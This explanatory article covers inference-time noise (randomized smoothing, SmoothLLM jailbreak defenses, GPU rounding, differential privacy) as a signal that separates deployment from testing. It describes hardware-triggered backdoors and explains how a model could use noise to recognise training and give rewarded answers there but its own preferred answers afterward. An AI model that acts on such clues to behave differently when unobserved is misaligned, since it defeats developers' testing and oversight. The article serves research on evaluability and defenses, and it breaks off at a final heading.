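# Inference-time noise as a sign that a model is deployed

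## What inference-time noise is and when it gives deployment away

Inference-time noise is randomness, or small numerical variation, that enters while a trained machine-learning model is producing an answer. Engineers add much of it on purpose, to make a model harder to fool or to protect the people whose data it holds. Some of it is an unintended effect of the hardware. Deployment is the real use of a model, as opposed to its training or testing. Noise is often present in one of these settings and absent in another, so anyone or anything that can detect it may have a clue about which setting the model is in.

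For example, developers might test a road-sign classifier on ordinary photographs and approve it. Before release, a security team might then put it behind a defense that makes many copies of each photograph, adds random noise to every copy, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The classifier itself would be unchanged, but it would now receive only noisy images after being tested only on clean ones, so a single image would be enough to distinguish deployment from testing. The test would not have caught a classifier built to behave well on clean images and badly on noisy ones.

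Developers test a model to predict how it will behave later, and this kind of difference undermines the prediction. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a language model named Beam, uses the word "evaluability" for whether developers can trust that results from before release carry over to the deployed model.

### Where the noise enters

Randomness can enter at several points between the question and the answer, for different reasons:

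- In the input. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the majority answer, which gives a mathematical guarantee that small enough tampering with the input cannot change the result.
- In the activations, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. Noise here makes one network behave like a collection of slightly different ones, so an attack tuned to one of them may fail on the next.
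- In the weights, the numbers the network learned in training. Noise here serves the same defense, and researchers have also tried it as a way to expose models that underperform on purpose.
- In the choice of output token. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a random choice among the likelier tokens keeps the text from turning repetitive.
- In the returned answer. A statistics office can blur a published count so that nobody can work out one person's record from it, and the owner of a commercial model can blur the probabilities it returns so that a customer cannot use them to train a cheap copy.
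- In the arithmetic. Rounding in the hardware has no purpose of its own. It is a by-product of computing fast with numbers of limited length.

*Faults That Fortify* (Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2026) reviews defenses that add noise to inputs, activations and weights, all of which work in much the same way. An attacker who wants to fool a classifier usually computes its gradients, which show what tiny change to the picture would move the answer most, and random variation makes those gradients unreliable. The attacker can still recover a usable gradient by averaging over many noisy runs, and too much noise lowers accuracy on legitimate inputs. Blurring the returned probabilities has a similar drawback. According to *DivQAT* (2025), a paper on protecting image models from copying, plain random noise is a bad strategy because the large amounts involved damage the owner's service.

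Privacy noise is inference-time noise only when it is in the answer or in the computation that produces the answer. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probabilities of a system's outputs, and engineers meet that limit by adding carefully measured random noise. In *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026), Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi catalog techniques that add this noise during training, and a model trained this way can answer with no noise.

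Dropout is another technique used mainly in training. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, describe the usual method, which sets each activation to zero with some probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average the same. (Gaussian noise instead adds to each activation a random number from a bell curve centered on zero.) Dropout discourages a network from depending on a few connections. Engineers normally switch it off after training because the answers are better without it, and many developers of recent language models don't use it at all.

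A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give an example in which a customer-service program chooses among four next steps, which the model scores at 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Software divides each score by the temperature, takes the exponential, and scales the results so that they add up to one. At temperature 1, the top option, looking up the customer's order, has a probability of about 64%. At temperature 0.5 it has 87%, and at temperature 2 only 45%. Temperature zero would mean dividing by zero, so programs treat it as a special case and always take the most likely token.

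Software usually gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom number generator, a fixed procedure that computes a long, random-looking sequence from a starting value called the seed. Prabhu and colleagues point out that whoever has the seed can compute the entire sequence. The same sequence can therefore look like noise to one party and be perfectly predictable to another. Hydari and Iqbal apply this to language models. If two copies of a model have the same text so far and their arithmetic agrees, they compute the same probabilities. With the same seed, they also pick the same next token, so their texts stay identical and the whole answer repeats word for word, at any temperature. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that lets users do this by setting a seed for each request, with an average slowdown of about 34%.

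### Rounding differences are often repeatable

The proviso about arithmetic matters a great deal, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which has a limited number of significant digits, so they round after each addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a three-digit example in which 1230 plus 23.4 is stored as 1250 instead of 1253.4. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 in the first step. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

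Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, show the same effect between two graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. If every cell of a 100 by 100 grid contains 0.01, the squares of the entries add up to exactly 1, but an Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994 and an Nvidia H100 returned 0.99999905. Neither chip is faulty. The software selects a different multiplication routine for each, and the routines group the partial sums differently, which changes the rounding errors.

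This noise is repeatable rather than random. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large matrices a thousand times on one GPU and got identical bits every time. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes agreement from run to run on one device as typical, though two generations of chip need not use the same routine. The paper reports tests of seven multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100. None of the seven gave the same bits on all three chips with an existing method that relies on Nvidia's own routines, but all seven did with a routine that fixes the order of addition in advance. Because such differences repeat, they can serve better than random noise would as a fingerprint, a pattern in outputs or internal values that identifies how, or on what system, a model is running.

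Rounding can still look random to a user. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service, and the batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, and so the rounding. The same question can then get two different answers at temperature zero, although the server would give exactly the same answer if it processed the same batch again.

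Tiny numerical differences can have large effects on text. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran language models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve. In one pair of runs, the model's most likely next word was "know" in the first, by 49.75% to 43.91% over "have", and "have" in the second, by 46.65% to 46.64% over "know". From that word on, the model was continuing a different text in each run. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones almost eliminated the variation in accuracy on those problems.

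### Three observers

An outside user who sees only a model's answers might use such differences to learn about the system that produced them. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who has only chat access and wants to identify the serving program, the attention software and the GPU. An attacker could use this information to choose known security holes to try, and an honest customer could use it to check whether the provider is using the hardware it promised. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds the provider's batch size and load to what an outsider might learn, and mentions earlier work that detects an unannounced swap to a cheaper, less precise version of a model. In all these cases, the user learns which defense or system is in place. The user usually knows already that the model is deployed, simply from using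 it.

A supplier who alters the model before delivery doesn't need to watch it afterward. In the scenario that Möller and colleagues consider, the customer develops and inspects the model on small machines and runs it in production on more powerful ones. The supplier prepares the model to misclassify a chosen input only on the production hardware, so it passes inspection even if engineers test that input on a development machine. This is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only under a chosen condition, which here is the way a particular chip rounds numbers.

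Finally, the model itself might detect the noise. Fornasiere and colleagues found that language models can report noise in their own activations, and they raise the possibility of "training awareness", an ability to recognize training from a regularizer such as dropout. They also describe why a model might come to use this ability. If trainers reward one answer while the model's own computation favors another, giving the rewarded answer during training avoids an update that would change the model. After training there is no update to avoid, so a model that could tell the difference could give the rewarded answer during training and the one its own computation favors afterward. Training awareness is closely related to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which researchers have mostly studied through the wording of prompts. Noise in the activations is present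 whatever the wording of the prompt, so a tester cannot remove this clue by writing more realistic prompts.

### Detecting noise, inferring deployment, acting on it

A model may be able to detect noise without being able to identify when it is deployed, or identify when it is deployed without behaving differently there. An experiment that shows only that a model detects noise therefore does not establish either of the other two claims.

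Detection means that an observer can separate noisy runs from noise-free ones better than chance, without too many false alarms. It depends on how strong the noise is and what the observer can see. An observer can also detect a difference and be wrong about its source. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standard prompt template inserts the current date, so experiments that ran past midnight unintentionally compared different prompts. Up to 37.6% of prompts then gave different outputs on different GPUs, which looked like a hardware effect but was caused by the date change.

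Detecting noise is evidence about deployment only if noise is more frequent, or less frequent, in deployment than in testing or training. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence as how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If noise is far more common in deployment than in testing, the ratio is high, and finding noise is good evidence of deployment. If noise is more common in testing, finding it points to a test. If it is equally common in both, the ratio is one, and even a perfect noise detector provides no evidence about whether the model is deployed. Repeated observations can make an observer certain that noise is present, but they do not change how common noise is in deployment relative to testing.

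Noise may be less frequent in deployment than in training. Omidi and colleagues train image models on a GPU at reduced voltage, where small random errors in the arithmetic make the finished models more robust. They then deploy the models at normal voltage, where the outputs are deterministic. Any sign of those errors would point to training, and their absence to deployment, though the errors are so small that a finished model is about equally accurate at either voltage. What noise reveals also depends on which alternative to deployment the observer is considering. Dropout can help distinguish deployment from training, but not from a test, since engineers normally switch it off for both tests and deployment.

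*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the condition mathematically. Let I be the mutual information between everything a model observes and the setting it is in, which measures how much the observations reduce uncertainty about whether the model is being tested. Let B be the largest loss that a single action can cause. Then the average loss in deployment differs from the average loss in testing by at most B × √(2I), so there is no gap when I is zero. The derivation assumes that the same action counts as equally harmful in both settings. The bound allows for a worst-case model that exploits every clue, so a large I shows only that a gap is possible. I also covers all clues together. Matched noise, which has the same kind, strength and frequency in testing as in deployment, removes only one of them. Many others remain, including the formatting of prompts and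 the available tools.

The claim that a model acts on the signal needs separate evidence. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes the detectability of such signals from their strategic exploitation. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) goes further, arguing that researchers have no reliable one-to-one mapping between a model's internal representation of its situation, its statements about that situation and its actions. Beam's developers, for instance, compared how often the model's output stated that it was being tested in safety tests and in deployment traffic. The rates were similar except in a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), but the *Beam Model Technical Report* cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. A change in behavior is also ambiguous, because noise can degrade a model's answers directly. For example, a road-sign classifier may misread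 more signs in deployment than in its test because the pictures are grainier, even if it has no representation of deployment.

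## Randomized smoothing of classifiers and prompts

The defense in the road-sign example is randomized smoothing. It adds all of its noise to the input, so the model receives the noise directly, and a formula gives the amount of protection the noise provides.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) sets out the standard form of the method, which works with any existing classifier, called the base classifier. The software makes n copies of the input image and adds an independent random number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, to every color value in each copy. The base classifier labels each copy, and the software returns the most common label if its lead is large enough to pass a statistical test. Otherwise it abstains.

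Certifying an answer takes many more copies:

1. The software runs 100 noisy copies and takes the most common label as its guess.
2. It runs 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many get that label.
3. From this count it computes pA, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the label. The bound is wrong at most 0.1% of the time.
4. It takes pB = 1 − pA as an upper bound on the probability of any other label.
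5. It computes the certified radius, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)). Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left.

If a change to the image has a length less than R, it cannot alter the smoothed classifier's most probable label. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the color values, which are scaled from 0 to 1.

Suppose that σ is 0.25 and that 99,100 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "stop sign". Then pA is about 0.99 and pB about 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.33 and −2.33, and R is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58. An attacker could reach that limit by changing a single color value by 148 of its 255 levels, a thousand values by nearly 5 levels each, or all 150,528 values of a 224×224 color image by less than half a level each. Any attack that stays under the limit fails.

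The proof considers the worst base classifier that would still produce this vote. Cohen and colleagues show that this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the original image is 2.33σ from the boundary. An attacker who moves the image by 0.25, which is one σ, leaves it 1.33σ away, and about 91% of the copies still get the right label. The share falls to one half only when the change reaches 0.58.

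A larger σ increases all these distances but makes the copies harder to recognize. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues got 67% of labels right with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1. Certification is also slow, taking 110 seconds per ImageNet picture, compared with 0.15 seconds for answering with 100 copies and no certificate.

### What the base classifier receives

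The noise is much larger than the tampering it protects against. With σ = 0.25, the noise added to 150,528 values has a length near 0.25 × √150,528, or about 97, roughly 167 times the radius in the example. The copies look like very grainy photographs.

An observer could estimate the noise level σ from a single noisy copy of an image. If the copy were pure noise, the standard deviation of its d values would estimate σ with a typical relative error of 1/√(2d), or about 0.2% for 150,528 values. A real photograph also varies because of what it shows, so the observer would do better to use a flat region, such as a patch of even sky. A 32×32 patch has 3,072 color values, which gives an error of about 1.3%. That would be enough to tell σ = 0.25 from σ = 0.26, and easily enough to tell a noisy patch from a clean one.

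An even simpler sign may be color values below 0 or above 1, which an ordinary image can't contain. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so adding it pushes some values outside that range. With σ = 0.25, this happens to at least 4.5% of the values on average, or more than 6,800 in a 224×224 image, unless the software clips them back into range.

These figures describe the information in the image and do not establish that any base classifier uses it. The nearest experimental evidence comes from research on generating images. *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same 1/√(2d) error for a single picture blended with noise. In a simulation on 15,000 photographs of 64×64 pixels, at noise levels from 0.1 to 0.9, the plausible noise levels for a given noisy image clustered tightly around the true one. The paper also found that many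 image generators work nearly as well when the network isn't given the noise level, which suggests that networks can extract it when their task requires it. A classifier trained to name objects has a different task, so finding out whether it represents σ would take an experiment on its activations.

Noise is harder to measure in some pictures because gravel or film grain can look like added noise. *A Statistical Theory for Blind Denoising* (Shen, 2026) quantifies this problem for an estimator that knows exactly which clean images are likely. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the best achievable squared error in estimating 1/σ² is 1/d + k²/d², where k measures the complexity of the set of possible clean images (roughly, the logarithm of the number of small regions needed to cover it). This complexity reduces accuracy only slightly while k is below √d, which is about 388 for a 224×224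 color image. Above that, the unsquared error grows in proportion to k. The theorem assumes that the noise lies between two fixed positive levels, so it covers measuring noise but not detecting whether there is any. Detection is usually easier when σ is as large as 0.25.

Whether the noise reveals deployment depends on how developers trained and tested the system. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images, because a classifier trained only on clean images may mislabel noisy ones. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues likewise found in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) that smoothing is ineffective without noise in training. Noise therefore does little to distinguish deployment from training in a well-built smoothed classifier. It can still distinguish deployment from testing, as in the road-sign example, unless the testers add matching noise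 to their photographs.

Some developers use noise only in training, as Omidi and colleagues do with their low-voltage hardware. Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues (2023), in *May the Noise be with you*, inject Gaussian noise into a network's first layer and remove it after training.

The certificate does not protect against a base classifier that exploits the difference between clean and noisy images. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier and guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. If a supplier built the base classifier to misread grainy stop signs as speed-limit signs, nearly all the noisy copies would get the wrong label, and because the vote would be nearly unanimous, the wrong answer would have a large certified radius. Running the complete defense on labeled photographs would reveal this at once.

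### What a user can learn by asking twice

A user of the smoothed classifier sees only the final label, not the noisy copies. The user can test for randomness by sending the same image repeatedly and checking whether the label changes. If each query independently returns the usual label with probability p, the chance that at least one of N queries returns a different label is 1 − p^N. For p = 0.99 and N = 100, this is about 63%.

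Majority votes push p toward 1 and make the randomness hard to detect. For an image near the boundary between two classes, the base classifier might give the more likely label to 60% of noisy copies. A defense that used one copy per answer would return the other label 40% of the time, and a few repeated queries would expose it. With 101 copies per answer, the vote returns the less likely label only about 2% of the time, so twenty identical queries expose the defense with a probability of about one third. With 1,001 copies, this happens less than once in a billion queries. Most images are not so close to a boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies agree, even 101 copies make a reversal too rare to observe.

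A user who can choose the images has better options. One is to blend a picture of one class gradually into a picture of another until the answers start to alternate, because at the boundary between the classes the vote stays unstable however many copies are used. Another is to wait for the classifier to abstain, since an ordinary classifier always returns a label. On ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' method abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. At the 12% rate, twenty different photographs would produce at least one abstention about 92% of the time, without any repeated queries.

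Noise is easier to detect from scores than from labels. If the service reported that 90 of 100 copies agreed, the count would vary by about 3 from one query to the next, so two identical queries would usually be enough to detect the noise. Rounding differences can also change a score between identical queries, so the user would have to consider the size of the change.

### Retries and fixed seeds

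The variation that reveals a randomized defense can also help defeat it. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who needs only one misclassification and can resubmit the same image any number of times. This attacker needs no gradients or scores. Lucas and colleagues call the defense's weakness to such an attack the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who ask their parents for something until they get it.

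The argument uses the same p^N. If a randomized classifier labels each of 1,000 images correctly 99% of the time, it gets about 990 right on one attempt. With a fixed seed, every query receives the same noise, so those 990 stay right however often the attacker asks. With fresh noise for each query, the classifier labels only about 366 of the images correctly on all 100 of 100 attempts, because 0.99^100 is about 0.366. Most real images have a p very close to 1 and a few are near a decision boundary, so accuracy falls more slowly than in this example, but retries can never raise it.

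Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each test image through the base classifier, shuffled the resulting labels and divided them into groups of size n. The most common label in each group served as one prediction of a smoothed classifier that uses n copies, and these predictions gave a value of p for each image. For comparison, they made a deterministic version by resetting the seed before each prediction. As the number of attempts grew, the randomized version became less accurate than the deterministic one at every n they tried, including the n = 100 that Cohen and colleagues used.

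Lucas and colleagues also attacked both versions with a standard gradient method. The two resisted it equally well with about five or more copies. The researchers conclude that the practical robustness of smoothing comes from combining answers for many points around the original image, whether or not the noise changes between queries.

Fixing the seed invalidates the certificate, which requires the 100,000 copies to be a random sample that the attacker could not anticipate. An attacker who knows the noise patterns can look for a change that works against those patterns in particular. Lucas and colleagues describe a discord between theory and experiment, however, because their attack did no better against known noise than against unknown noise once there were at least five copies.

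With a fixed seed, a user who repeats a query gets the same answer every time and learns nothing from the repetition, but the base classifier still receives grainy images, which are as strong evidence as before.

The results for another defense, DiffPure, are less clear. DiffPure adds noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove both the noise and any tampering. Lucas and colleagues measured its accuracy under attack as 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two patterns, and 88% when the noise was fully random. With three patterns in rotation, it did as well as the random version. They emphasize that the fixed version keeps 76% of the random version's robustness, but the gap of 21 percentage points is still large. Changing the noise may protect the classifier, or it may only weaken the attack used to measure the protection.

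Later work somewhat supports the second explanation. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an open dispute over how to treat randomness in such evaluations, and cites one in which the robustness of diffusion defenses fell to 16.8% once the evaluators controlled the randomness. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a successor to DiffPure, points out that evaluating DiffPure reliably takes a lot of computation, but that using less risks a false sense of security. The 88% figure is therefore better evidence about one attack than about DiffPure's true robustness.

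### Where randomness helps

Certificates are one reason to keep the noise random. They cover every change below the certified radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, which experiments with particular attacks cannot do. They hold only if the noise is what the theorem assumes, and *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) showed that tampering with the source of the noise can make certificates false.

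Randomness also hinders attackers who must search for a harmful image through queries. Without access to the network's internals, they cannot compute a gradient, so they estimate one by sending slightly different images and comparing the results. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) points out that this method assumes the output corresponds exactly to the image the attacker sent, an assumption that a little noise breaks. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the noise neutralized most of eight attacks with little loss of normal accuracy, and adding it took one line of code.

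*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) found that the strength of this protection depends on the ratio between the defender's noise and the changes the attacker makes while probing. A rough calculation explains why. Suppose the attacker moves the image by a small distance h and the defender's noise moves it randomly by about σ along the same direction. The random part of the difference in scores is then about σ/h times the part the attacker wants to measure. Averaging m repetitions shrinks the random part by a factor of √m, so the attacker needs on the order of (σ/h)² repetitions. If the noise is ten times the size of the probe, each comparison takes about a hundred times as many queries. A larger probe reduces that number but measures the classifier's behavior near the original image less accurately.

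Noise inside the network can have the same effect. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) added noise to a model's intermediate layers. This made the model more resistant to attackers who receive scores and to those who receive only labels, with little loss of accuracy.

Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness helps against query-based attacks. Their objection concerns attackers who know the model's internals or can simply retry. These positions are compatible because noise disrupts the accurate measurements needed to find an image that works, but an attacker who already has an image that works occasionally can keep submitting it. Limiting or charging for queries makes both attacks harder. Caching answers to exact duplicates would do little, because an attacker can change one color value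 by one level and receive fresh noise.

A defense cannot easily use randomness against an attacker's searches and also hide it, because the defense works by making answers vary, and a user can detect that variation by repeating a query. A smoothed classifier that uses 10,000 noisy copies of the input per answer shows almost no variation, but it also gives the attacker stable labels to work with. Its protection then comes from the vote and the certificate.

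### Noise that a language model can read

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted smoothing to language models as a defense against jailbreaks. It mainly targets attacks that append a string of machine-optimized gibberish to a harmful request. When Robey and colleagues changed 10% of the string's characters, by inserting random characters or overwriting a continuous stretch, the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time.

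The defense makes N copies of the prompt and randomly alters a share q of the characters in each one. It alters characters throughout the prompt because the defender does not know whether there is an attack string or where it might be. The model answers every copy, and a judge program decides which answers are jailbroken. The defense then returns one of the answers that match the majority verdict. Like image smoothing, the method comes with a certificate, which in this case assumes that an attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when k or more of its characters change.

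This defense adds noise to the text of the prompt. With q at 10%, the question "What is the capital of France?" might reach the model as "What iK the cap&tal of Fr7nce?" People make typing errors, but they rarely put an ampersand in the middle of "capital". A prompt of 240 characters would contain 24 random replacements, most of them unlike human typing errors. This evidence is in the prompt itself, so a language model can receive it without access to its own activations.

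Altered characters are better evidence of a smoothing defense than of deployment, because researchers who evaluate SmoothLLM also send corrupted prompts. If few real services use the defense, most prompts corrupted this way may come from tests, and a model that took them as a sign of deployment would usually be wrong. If many services used it, corrupted prompts would suggest deployment, since most test prompts are clean.

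Later versions use less conspicuous noise, mainly to preserve the quality of the answers. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces character noise with paraphrases and other changes that preserve the meaning, because altering characters improves robustness but harms normal performance too much. The copies then read like ordinary requests. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) leaves the text unchanged and adds noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model converts its tokens into. A model could therefore detect the noise only through its effect on the computation.

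Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combine character noise with repair. They argue that models are not trained on prompts corrupted in this way and may respond to them unpredictably. Their defense therefore adds noise to each copy of the prompt and then rewrites it, for instance with a spelling check, a translation or a summary, before the model answers. If most of the answers are refusals, the user receives one of them. Otherwise, the system sends the original prompt to the model and returns that answer. This answer is not among those judged for the vote, so the vote would not catch a model that behaved well on rewritten prompts and badly on original ones.

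Lin and colleagues also calculate that a vote over N altered copies refuses a harmful request with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy leads to a refusal with probability at least ½ + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N)). For 95% reliability, a refusal probability of about 89% per copy is enough with ten copies, and about 62% with a hundred. Voting can therefore make a modest tendency to refuse dependable, but if most altered copies still produce a harmful answer, adding copies makes that outcome more certain.

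### Prompt smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Two recent studies weaken the case for SmoothLLM's original guarantee. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the guarantee's k-unstable assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attack success rate declined gradually as more characters changed, whereas the assumption requires a sudden drop to zero. In one case on Llama 2, the fitted curve gives a success rate of about 4.4% after six character changes and levels off near 1.3%.

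A proposed weaker certificate tolerates a small attack success rate ε after k changes. In the worked example, a 240-character prompt contains a 100-character attack string, and the defense alters 24 characters, on average ten of them in the string. With k = 6 and ε = 5%, ten copies are typically enough to certify that the defense succeeds at least 95% of the time. An operator has to measure k and ε for each model and attack, so the guarantee does not extend to new kinds of attack.

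Many current jailbreaks are fluent requests with no fragile string, such as a story in which a character explains how to make a weapon. A few wrong letters do not change what they ask for. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested defenses on 100 such prompts, with six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. They tested SmoothLLM with ten copies and 10% of characters replaced, semantic smoothing, and self-denoised smoothing, which hides 30% of the tokens and has the same model fill the gaps. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

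| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 36 | 32 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 28 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1, Qwen 3.6 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of all six | 13.33 | 15.17 | 10.66 | 16.00 |

The average change under SmoothLLM is too small to show that the defense does harm, but there is no sign that it helps. Whether an attack succeeded depended much more on the model than on the defense. Self-denoised smoothing halved the attack success rate on Granite 4.1 and raised it on Phi-4. According to Pratap and colleagues, this defense is limited because the visible 70% of a role-play prompt almost determines the missing 30%, so a model that fills the gaps well also restores the attack. Self-denoised smoothing is also the easiest of the three defenses for a model to notice,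 because it explicitly tells the model to repair a damaged prompt.

The attack success rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM, the largest increase in the single-turn tests. A simple comparison of 24 and 38 successes in 100 gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is weak evidence because this was the most extreme of 30 combinations of model and defense. If the effect is real, it matters for testing even if Phi-4 cannot recognize the defense. Developers who tested the model alone would expect about a quarter of these attacks to succeed, but more than a third would succeed against the deployed system. The altered characters might simply make a harmful request harder to recognize.

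## Privacy noise in database answers

Privacy noise is usually added to what a system returns, to protect the people whose records the system holds, whereas smoothing adds noise to what a model receives, to protect the model. Suppose a hospital lets researchers ask how many patients in a town have HIV. If the answers were exact, someone who asked just before and just after a particular patient joined the records could work out that patient's status by subtracting one count from the other.

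Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the answers, and this limit has an exact definition. Let D and D′ be any two databases that differ in one person's record, and let M be the randomized procedure that answers questions. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Many systems use a looser version, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side.

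The standard way to meet this definition for counts is the Laplace mechanism. The software takes the true count and adds a random number x from the Laplace distribution, whose density, (ε/2)e^(−ε|x|), peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. One person can change the count by at most 1, and shifting the peak by 1 changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

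The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1. If the true count is 230, the hospital's database might answer 241 the first time and 222 the second. Two answers to the same query almost surely differ, and even if the software rounds them to whole numbers, they match only about 2.5% of the time. As long as the records have not changed in between, two queries are usually enough to show that the database adds noise.

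One answer shows very little about any patient. Since e^0.1 is 1.105, no answer is more than 1.105 times as likely with a given person's record as without it. A user who started with even odds on whether a certain patient was in the count could move from 50% to 52.5% at most. The guarantee therefore hides the data and not the presence of noise. It also holds when the mechanism is public, because the proof assumes that the user knows ε and the shape of the distribution, and is ignorant only of the random numbers themselves. (Rounding or timing faults in the software that generates those numbers can break the guarantee in practice.)

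This noise could signal that a model is deployed if developers test without it. A team that tests on invented records has nobody's privacy to protect and may leave the noise off. Any program that queries the database, including a language model that uses it as a tool, could then tell the live database from the test copy by running the same query twice and comparing the answers.

### Averaging and the privacy budget

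Repeating a query reveals the noise, but averaging the answers can also remove it, which is called an averaging attack. Laplace noise averages to zero, so the mean of n independent answers has an error of about 14/√n, or 1.4 after 100 queries and 0.14 after 10,000. About 3,100 queries would be enough to find the exact count with 95% confidence.

The definition of differential privacy accounts for repeated queries, because the factors for separate answers multiply. Ten answers at ε = 0.1 can shift the odds about a person by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A hundred can shift them by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. To keep the guarantee, the database's owner has to set a total in advance, called the privacy budget, and stop answering when users have used it up. Users gain nothing by splitting the budget into many small queries. A total of ε = 1 allows one answer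 with a standard deviation of 1.4, or ten answers with a standard deviation of 14 each, whose average has a standard deviation of about 4.5.

Privacy budgets are unpopular with analysts, who may want to ask thousands of questions while they explore a dataset. The German company Aircloak and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems developed Diffix to work without a budget. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* points out that Diffix, despite its name, is not differentially private.

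### Sticky noise

Diffix allows unlimited queries because it uses "sticky" noise, which is the same whenever the query is the same. The software seeds its random number generator from the query, so a user who repeats a query can't average out the noise or tell from the repeated answers that there is any. A user could still detect the noise by checking whether related answers are consistent, since the noisy counts of men aged 37 and women aged 37 would usually not add up to the noisy count of everyone aged 37.

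The version of Diffix that researchers attacked in 2018 used two kinds of noise, static and dynamic. For a count of people who are male, aged 37 and living in ZIP code 48828, it added one static and one dynamic number for each of the three conditions, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum of the six numbers has a variance of 6, so the answer is typically off by about 2.4. A single answer with Laplace noise of the same variance would have an ε of about 0.58.

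The seed of a static number comes from the text of the condition and a secret value, so "Age = 37" contributes the same static noise to every query it appears in. The seed of a dynamic number also includes the identifiers of everyone the whole query selects, so it changes completely if one person enters or leaves the result. According to the makers' paper *Diffix-Birch* (2018), static noise defends against averaging, and dynamic noise defends against difference attacks, in which someone compares two queries that differ by one person.

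*Specification of Diffix Dogwood* (Francis, 2021) explains why each condition needs its own noise. An attacker who wants the exact number of women could add the number of women aged 20 to the number of women not aged 20, then do the same for 21, 22 and so on. Every pair has the same true total but different noise for age, so averaging the totals removes that noise. The static noise for "female" is the same in every query, so averaging doesn't remove it and the final figure is still wrong.

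Diffix also refuses to answer when a query selects too few people. The threshold is itself noisy, with a mean of four.

### How the noise gave people away

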